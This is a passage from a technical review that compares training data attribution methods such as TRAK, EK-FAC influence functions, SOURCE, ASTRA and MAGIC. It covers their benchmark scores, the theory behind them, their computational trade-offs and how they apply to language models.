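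TRAK scored higher than datamodels on all three datasets and took 125 to 275 times less computation. Park and colleagues say it takes 100 to 1,000 times less than comparably effective methods. TracIn, which adds up dot products between gradients at several points during training, scored below 0.08 on every dataset.

The datamodels here were fitted using far fewer networks than the 300,000 in the original CIFAR-10 experiment, and datamodels overtake TRAK when they have enough networks. The table therefore shows only that TRAK is more accurate with a modest amount of computation. The influence functions covered only the last layer of each network, as in the datamodels experiments, so the same caution applies to their low scores.

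TRAK also improves with more models. With 100, it scored 0.413 on CIFAR-10 and 0.589 on QNLI. If the noise in these CIFAR-10 networks was similar to what Vary and colleagues later measured, even a perfect method would have scored only about 0.77, so TRAK's CIFAR-10 score was roughly half the highest possible.

TRAK's scores for individual images match those of datamodels much less closely. Among the CIFAR-10 training images to which a datamodel gives any weight, the rank correlation between TRAK and datamodel scores was 0.26 with 100 TRAK models, compared with 0.03 for influence functions. TRAK can predict the effect of training on a random half of the data fairly well and still differ from a datamodel in which images it ranks as most important.

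### Which parts matter

TRAK's LDS rises sharply with the number of models in the ensemble. On CIFAR-2, Park and colleagues measured 0.096 with one model, 0.203 with five and 0.516 with 100. One model was enough to beat the earlier gradient-based methods they tested, but not by a wide margin, since TracIn scored 0.056 with 100 models.

Two methods reduce the amount of training TRAK needs. One is to take several checkpoints, or saved states, from each run. A hundred checkpoints from only five CIFAR-10 runs scored 0.329, compared with 0.355 for a hundred separate runs. The other is to stop training early. Ensembles of 100 models scored 0.293 after 15 epochs and 0.308 after 25, but only 0.100 after one.

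Removing the inverse matrix, so that the method compares gradients directly, cut the LDS on CIFAR-2 from 0.499 to 0.056. With 100 models, using only the last layer's features cut the LDS from 0.413 to 0.120 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.589 to 0.195 on QNLI. Park and colleagues note that last-layer TRAK is almost identical to their influence function baseline, which scored a similar 0.19 on QNLI. Much of TRAK's lead over that baseline therefore comes from using the whole network's gradients, which an influence function could also use.

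A larger projection dimension k preserves dot products better, but the LDS rises only up to a point and then falls. The best k increases with the size of the ensemble. Park and colleagues suspect that compression also acts as a regulariser, as damping does in other methods. This is consistent with the algebra, because as k approaches the number of training examples, ΦᵀΦ tends to have some very small eigenvalues, and inverting them amplifies noise. A larger ensemble averages out more of that noise.

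### What theory supports

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma is a weak justification for the compression step. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, note that the lemma preserves distances and dot products, whereas influence depends on the inverse of a matrix that the projection also changes. They prove that, without damping, compression preserves influence for all training gradients only if k is at least the rank of the curvature matrix. In a large network, that rank is usually close to the number of training examples. TRAK used k = 20,000 for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, so it has no such guarantee.

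Damping lowers the necessary k, which then grows with the effective dimension, the sum of λⱼ/(λⱼ+λ) over the eigenvalues λⱼ of the curvature matrix, where λ is the damping constant. Directions with curvature far above λ each add nearly 1 to this sum and those far below add almost nothing, so the sum can be much smaller than the rank. This is a worst-case theory and doesn't imply that TRAK's scores are bad. But TRAK's success can't come from accurately reproducing the undamped influence function, because the LDS falls when k gets too large.

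*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares each approximation with the true effect of deleting one example and retraining. The Newton step adds negligible error, but linearising adds an error of the same order of magnitude as the effect being estimated. In a simulated three-class problem, the linearised estimates of an example's effect on itself were typically 1.6 to 1.8 times too large.

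TRAK's approximations can preserve the gap between training examples that strongly affect a prediction and those that barely do. Tong and colleagues compared two extremes, a test example identical to a training example and one unrelated to it. Linearising distorts both effects but leaves the first much larger. Compression can then close the gap, because it shrinks the large effect by a factor of k/d, where d is the number of parameters, and the small one only by √(k/d). To keep the two apart, k must be much larger than d/‖β*‖², where β* is the vector of true parameters that generated the data. If finished scores are averaged over M models, Mk has to meet this bound instead of k. TRAK averages Q separately, which keeps the gap but leaves an error in the size of the scores that adding more models doesn't remove.

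They also tested a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 with 1,800 parameters. For each of 100 test images, they asked which of 100 training images had the largest positive effect. Before compression, the approximation picked the right one 75 times. After compression, it was right 68 times with k = 1,350, 44 times with k = 900, and 26 times with k = 450.

These results hold under conditions that deep networks seldom meet. The model must have fewer parameters than training examples, the curvature must be well away from zero in every direction, and the linearised problem must have a single minimum. Tong and colleagues verified their assumptions for linear models and one-layer networks. Park and colleagues' fact-tracing experiment used a language model with 300 million parameters, about 1.6 million training texts and k = 4,000. The theory explains how TRAK's scores could have the wrong magnitudes and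 still be useful, but it can't establish that this happens in a network of that size.

### Tests that don't use the LDS

TRAK's results on the LDS are open to the objection that Park and colleagues, by their own account, designed the method to optimise that score. They used the LDS on CIFAR-2 to decide which terms to keep, and on CIFAR-10 to choose how many scores to set to zero. The second choice is fairly harmless, since they made it with the models TRAK had already used rather than those that tested it, and QNLI involved no such choice. The first is more serious, because a method tuned to predict the results of training on random halves of the data might be poor at everything else. The experiments in which they deleted specific examples and retrained are therefore stronger evidence.

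One of these used CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. For each of 100 image–caption pairs, the researchers removed the 400 training pairs with the highest scores, less than 0.5% of the data, and trained ten new models. Removing the pairs that TRAK scored highest lowered the similarity between the image and its caption by 0.36, on a scale where 1 is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of similarity in the dataset. Removing the 400 pairs that were most similar according to CLIP lowered it by 0.11, and removing those that TracIn scored highest had no significant effect.

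They also repeated the datamodels paper's brittleness test on CIFAR-10, where TRAK with 100 models did about as well as datamodels fitted to 50,000 models. Both experiments remove a small part of the full training set, so TRAK is useful beyond the random halves it was tuned on.

The most informative test used FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark that Akyürek and colleagues had built from encyclopedia abstracts labelled with the facts they state. Park and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-small, a multilingual language model, on the abstracts and selected facts that the model got right only after fine-tuning. For each fact, an attribution method had to find the abstracts stating it among 300 distractors. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct abstract always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. TRAK scored 0.42 and TracIn 0.09. BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use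 the model, scored 0.77.

Park and colleagues then took 50 of these facts, removed abstracts in three different ways, and fine-tuned again:

| Abstracts removed | Number | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's top 500 for each fact | 17,914 | 34% |
| BM25's top 500 for each fact | 18,146 | 10% |
| All those labelled as stating the facts | 10,780 | 12% |

Deleting every abstract labelled as stating a fact hardly stopped the model from learning it. Some labels may be missing, but Park and colleagues suggest two further reasons. A model can combine facts, such as learning that the largest pyramid is in Egypt from one text that places the pyramid in Giza and another that places Giza in Egypt. It can also use texts about other countries to learn a general pattern, such as how nationality names are formed from country names. The benchmark would count both kinds of abstract as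 wrong answers, and TRAK may be finding them.

They conclude that TRAK's poor retrieval is an artefact of the benchmark. The comparison with BM25 supports this, because almost the same number of abstracts was removed in each case. The comparison with the labelled abstracts is less even, because 40% fewer were removed. The model still got about two thirds of the facts right without the abstracts TRAK selected, so TRAK had identified only some of the text the model learned them from.

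Later work on other methods has found the same difference between texts that state a fact and texts that teach it to a model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) report in *Under the Influence* that BM25 also beats TrackStar at finding texts that state a fact. TrackStar is a more recent method that, like TRAK, compresses gradients and corrects for their correlations. In their own experiments, they trained small language models with and without the texts containing a given fact or grammatical construction. The examples that influence functions ranked highest were relevant on average, but didn't always contain that fact or construction.

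No method other than TRAK in the CLIP and fact-tracing tests used the Hessian or an approximation to it. The tests show that TRAK finds training data that matters, and does so better than similarity search or TracIn, but they don't show whether a well-built influence function would have found more.

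## Does TRAK still beat Hessian-based influence functions?

In comparisons published since 2024, influence functions that cover the whole network have usually predicted the results of retraining more accurately than TRAK, especially when only one trained model is available. TRAK still takes less compute to explain many outputs of the same model. Most of the newer comparisons come from Roger Grosse's group in Toronto, which develops the competing methods, just as the 2023 comparison came from TRAK's own developers.

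### The 2023 baseline

Park and colleagues computed their main influence function baseline with LiSSA, the iterative solver that Koh and Liang used. They applied it only to the last layer because with more layers it diverged or ran out of memory. More iterations improved the scores significantly, and they settled on 5,000 per test example. They also tried a much faster variant based on the Arnoldi iteration, which keeps only the directions in which the loss curves most steeply, but its scores poorly predicted the results of retraining.

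The long running times in that comparison are extrapolations. LiSSA has to solve a separate problem for every test example, so Park and colleagues timed it on 50 to 100 examples and scaled up to the full test set. Their estimate for CIFAR-10 was 20,000 minutes for 10,000 test images, or two minutes per image. To explain a single prediction from an already trained network, LiSSA would have been faster than TRAK, which needed 20 minutes to train its 20 networks and compute their gradients. TRAK was faster on the full test set because it did that work once for all the images.

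TRAK's developers found in 2023 that it beat the influence function software they could get to run. Their comparison can't show that TRAK handles curvature better, because the influence functions used only one layer and, on CIFAR-10 and QNLI, only one model.

### How EK-FAC makes the whole network affordable

EK-FAC doesn't use an iterative solver. It starts from the Gauss-Newton matrix and ignores curvature between weights in different layers, which leaves one smaller matrix to invert for each layer. These matrices are still too large, so it simplifies them further.

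The gradient of a layer's weights is a product of two vectors. One is a, the activations entering the layer, and the other is s, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. If a and s are statistically independent, the layer's curvature matrix splits into two factors:

$$G_{\text{layer}}\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[a a^{\top}]\otimes\mathbb{E}[s s^{\top}].$$

Here ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix has a trillion entries, while the two factors have a million each. Inverting the product only requires inverting the two factors.

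K-FAC, an older method, uses this product unchanged. But a and s are not independent, so the product gives the wrong amount of curvature in many directions. EK-FAC (the "E" stands for "eigenvalue-corrected") keeps the directions that the two factors define and measures the average squared gradient along each one. To apply the inverse, it rotates a gradient into those directions, divides by the measured values plus any damping, and rotates back. This takes little enough compute that *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* could use it on models with about 50 billion parameters.

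### Following the training run

EK-FAC still relies on the assumption that training reached a minimum. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* by following the training steps. If one example gets slightly less weight, every step that uses it moves the parameters a little differently, and later steps change the size of that difference. In a direction with curvature σ, a step with learning rate η multiplies the difference by 1 − ησ. Early differences therefore fade where the loss is steeply curved but persist where it is flat.

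Doing this calculation exactly by the usual method means storing the parameters at every step. As of 2024, the largest network on which Bae and colleagues knew of anyone doing so had 300,000 parameters. Their approximation, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each. The effects of the individual steps then form a geometric series, which has a simple sum. With a single segment of K steps, removing z moves the final parameters by roughly

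$$\frac{1}{n}\left(I-e^{-\eta K H}\right)H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

Only the factor in brackets is missing from the influence function. If ηK = 10, this factor is almost exactly 1 in a direction of curvature 10, so SOURCE agrees with the influence function there. In a direction of curvature 0.001, the inverse Hessian alone would multiply the gradient by 1,000, but SOURCE multiplies it by about 10, because training did not last long enough for the parameters to move further. The result is close to ordinary damping with λ = 1/(ηK), so the training schedule sets a value that users of influence functions otherwise have to choose. When there are several segments, SOURCE also accounts for how later training shrinks the effects of earlier segments.

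### EK-FAC and SOURCE against TRAK

Bae and colleagues compared the methods on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, using a three-layer network and about 6,000 training images. They scored every method against the same retrained networks, with half the data in each subset:

| Method | LDS, one model | LDS, ten models |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
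| EK-FAC influence functions | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, faster version | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

EK-FAC with one model scored higher than TRAK with ten. SOURCE used six saved checkpoints, so it took about six times as much computation as EK-FAC. Its faster version, which averages the parameters within each of three segments of training, took about three times as much. SOURCE on one training run still matched EK-FAC on ten. Feldman and Zhang's empirical influences, computed from 512 retrained networks, scored only 0.11.

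The other tasks included regression, handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and text classification. SOURCE scored highest on all of them with one model, and on all but CIFAR-10 with ten models. Bae and colleagues also removed the training examples that each method ranked highest for a prediction and retrained, to see whether the prediction became wrong. SOURCE did best on CIFAR-10 too in this test.

TRAK may have been at a disadvantage on FashionMNIST. Bae and colleagues compressed its gradients to 4,096 numbers, about two thirds of the number of training images, while Park and colleagues had used 40% of the number of training examples on CIFAR-10 and 8% on QNLI. Too long a projection lowers TRAK's LDS, especially with a small ensemble, so a shorter one might have raised its score above 0.08. SOURCE also used six checkpoints, while TRAK used only the last one. EK-FAC, however, had no such advantage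 over TRAK, and its settings were probably not ideal either, because it ran with almost no damping (10⁻⁸) to match TRAK's lack of any.

### What a more accurate inverse adds

EK-FAC's simplifications cost it accuracy, and Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, measured how much. Their method, ASTRA, starts from EK-FAC's answer and improves it with iterations like those of LiSSA. Let G be the Gauss-Newton matrix and v the gradient of the output. To find x = (G+λI)⁻¹v, a solver of this kind repeats the update

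$$x\;\leftarrow\;x-\alpha\big[(G+\lambda I)\,x-v\big].$$

The step size α must stay below one divided by the largest curvature, or the iteration may diverge. This limit makes progress in flat directions extremely slow. If the largest curvature is 10, α must be below 0.1, and reducing the error tenfold in a direction of curvature 0.001 takes about 23,000 steps without damping. ASTRA multiplies the bracketed correction by EK-FAC's approximate inverse, which lengthens the steps in flat directions and shortens them in steep ones. It usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations. A step size of 0.01 worked in all four settings for which Wang and colleagues plotted ASTRA's progress, while the best step size for the plain solver varied from 0.01 to 1.

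ASTRA's LDS was around 0.5 in many settings and often 0.6 with an ensemble. With a single model, it beat both EK-FAC and TRAK in most of these settings. The improvement was largest for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where an ensemble scored 0.6 with ASTRA and 0.25 with EK-FAC. ResNet-9 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same weights at many positions in an image. EK-FAC needs extra assumptions to handle this, such as that the gradients at different positions are uncorrelated.

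The CIFAR-10 result matters because TRAK's developers also tested on that dataset. TRAK scored 0.413 there in 2023 with 100 models and five retrainings per subset. Removing the retraining noise with Vary and colleagues' formula raises that score to about 0.54. ASTRA's 0.6 is higher even without this correction. The two scores come from different retrained networks and test images, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

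Wang and colleagues also found a likely reason the 2023 baselines failed. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, they restricted influence functions to directions whose curvature exceeded a threshold, and the LDS dropped substantially as they raised the threshold. The Arnoldi variant discards these flat, low-curvature directions. LiSSA converges slowest along them, and stopping it after J steps has nearly the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping, which suppresses flat directions most. TRAK's random projection doesn't single out flat directions, since every part of the gradient contributes to the compressed version.

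### Which approximations do the damage

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a more accurate Hessian gives better attributions, using networks small enough to compute the full Hessian. The influence function is derived for conditions that deep networks don't meet, so calculating it more exactly might not have improved the attributions. The experiments used 1,617 training images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and about 5,000 retraining runs for each network.

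LDS was generally higher when the curvature was more exact. The full Hessian scored highest or about equal highest, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix, the Gauss-Newton matrix without links between layers, EK-FAC and then K-FAC. The differences narrowed as training neared convergence. Hong and colleagues also measured how much each simplification contributed to the total drop in LDS from the full Hessian to K-FAC. In an eight-layer network, ignoring the links between layers accounted for 26% of the drop after 100 epochs and 47% after 1,000.

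TRAK doesn't treat layers separately. It compresses the gradient of the whole network at once, so its small matrix ΦᵀΦ includes curvature shared between layers. It still scored below EK-FAC on FashionMNIST, which suggests that compression and its other approximations lower its score more than treating layers separately lowers EK-FAC's. This is only an inference, because Hong and colleagues did not test TRAK, and ignoring links between layers does less harm in shallow networks like the one used for FashionMNIST.

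Networks that have trained only briefly are a problem for both TRAK and EK-FAC, which replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. After ten epochs, this replacement caused just 3.5% of the error in the curvature but 72% of the drop in LDS.

### Differentiating exactly

Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC, a rival to TRAK, differentiates exactly through every step of one training run instead of approximating the curvature. It recomputes intermediate states when it needs them rather than storing them all. Ilyas also helped develop datamodels and TRAK. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the data and repeated the run, MAGIC predicted the new outputs almost perfectly.

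That result is evidence that adding up first-order effects works well for small removals, and that older methods lose much of their accuracy when they approximate the derivative. It is weaker evidence about the usual LDS, where ensembles would still help because no derivative of a single run can remove the differences between runs.

MAGIC also needs a separate backward pass through the whole training run for each output it explains. TRAK does nearly all its computation before explaining the first output, and each further output takes one compressed gradient and some matrix arithmetic. MAGIC therefore suits a developer who has one important question about one run and can repeat that run exactly.

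### Settings that can change the ranking

Comparisons between these methods depend on settings that differ from paper to paper. The most important setting for influence functions is damping. Park and colleagues used 0.01 with LiSSA, Bae and colleagues used 10⁻⁸ with EK-FAC, and Wang and colleagues used the value implied by SOURCE for both EK-FAC and ASTRA. Too much damping suppresses the flat directions that Wang and colleagues found important. The corresponding setting for TRAK is the length of its compressed gradients.

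Bae and colleagues kept the squashing layer that Park and colleagues had removed from their QNLI model, and used a different optimiser, so the QNLI scores in the two papers can't be used to rank TRAK against EK-FAC. A fair test would tune each method on one set of retrained models and score it on another, but this retraining usually takes too much compute.

### Language models

The most direct evidence comes from fine-tuning GPT-2 on WikiText-2. Bae et al. and Wang et al. left TRAK out of this test because they had no public version of it for language modelling. Vary et al. ran both TRAK and EK-FAC. Ten-model EK-FAC scored 0.464, close to the 0.468 previously reported for the same setup, but the paper plots TRAK's results without listing the scores.

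These experiments fine-tune a small existing model on 4,656 pieces of text. Attributing a large model's outputs to its pretraining data is a different problem, partly because there is usually only one training run. On FashionMNIST, TRAK lost more than two thirds of its LDS when it used one model instead of ten, while EK-FAC lost a third and SOURCE about an eighth. Language model developers save checkpoints, which can partly replace separate models, but Park and colleagues took theirs from five runs, and it is unclear how well checkpoints from a single run would work.

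Pretraining also stops well before convergence, and developers then train the model further on other data. Bae and colleagues imitated both conditions on a small scale. They first trained networks for only three epochs on data with deliberate errors, such as wrong labels for 30% of the FashionMNIST images. Here EK-FAC did worse than TracIn, which uses no curvature, and SOURCE did best. They then trained networks on one dataset followed by another and asked how the first had affected the final model. TRAK and EK-FAC cannot represent separate stages, so for those methods the researchers treated the two datasets as one. SOURCE could estimate the effects of the first stage alone, and again performed strongly. In both experiments, SOURCE using one model typically beat its competitors using ten.

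SOURCE needs checkpoints and a record of the learning rates, which outsiders seldom have. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that its assumption of constant curvature within a segment may also fail when a large transformer is pretrained from scratch. Using more segments would help but would require more computation. TRAK and EK-FAC can still be used on a released model with no training record if the training data is available, but neither is well suited to a model that was trained in several stages.

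TRAK's main advantage at this scale is storage. To find the most influential documents, both methods need the gradient of every candidate training document. For the GPT-2 experiment, the full gradients would fill about 2.3 terabytes, but compressing each one to 2,048 numbers reduces the total to 38 megabytes. TRAK can compute the compressed gradients once and store them, while EK-FAC normally recomputes the gradients for each new batch of questions. If a model saw each document about once in pretraining, recomputing every gradient takes roughly as much computation as pretraining did. EK-FAC users can avoid much of this by first selecting candidates with a keyword search, but they then miss any influential document that shares few words with the output.

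Bae and colleagues note that SOURCE could also use randomly compressed gradients, as TRAK does. It would still account for the training run, and repeated queries would take little compute. Its accuracy would depend on how much information the compression loses, and the LDS couldn't measure that effect for a model too large to retrain.
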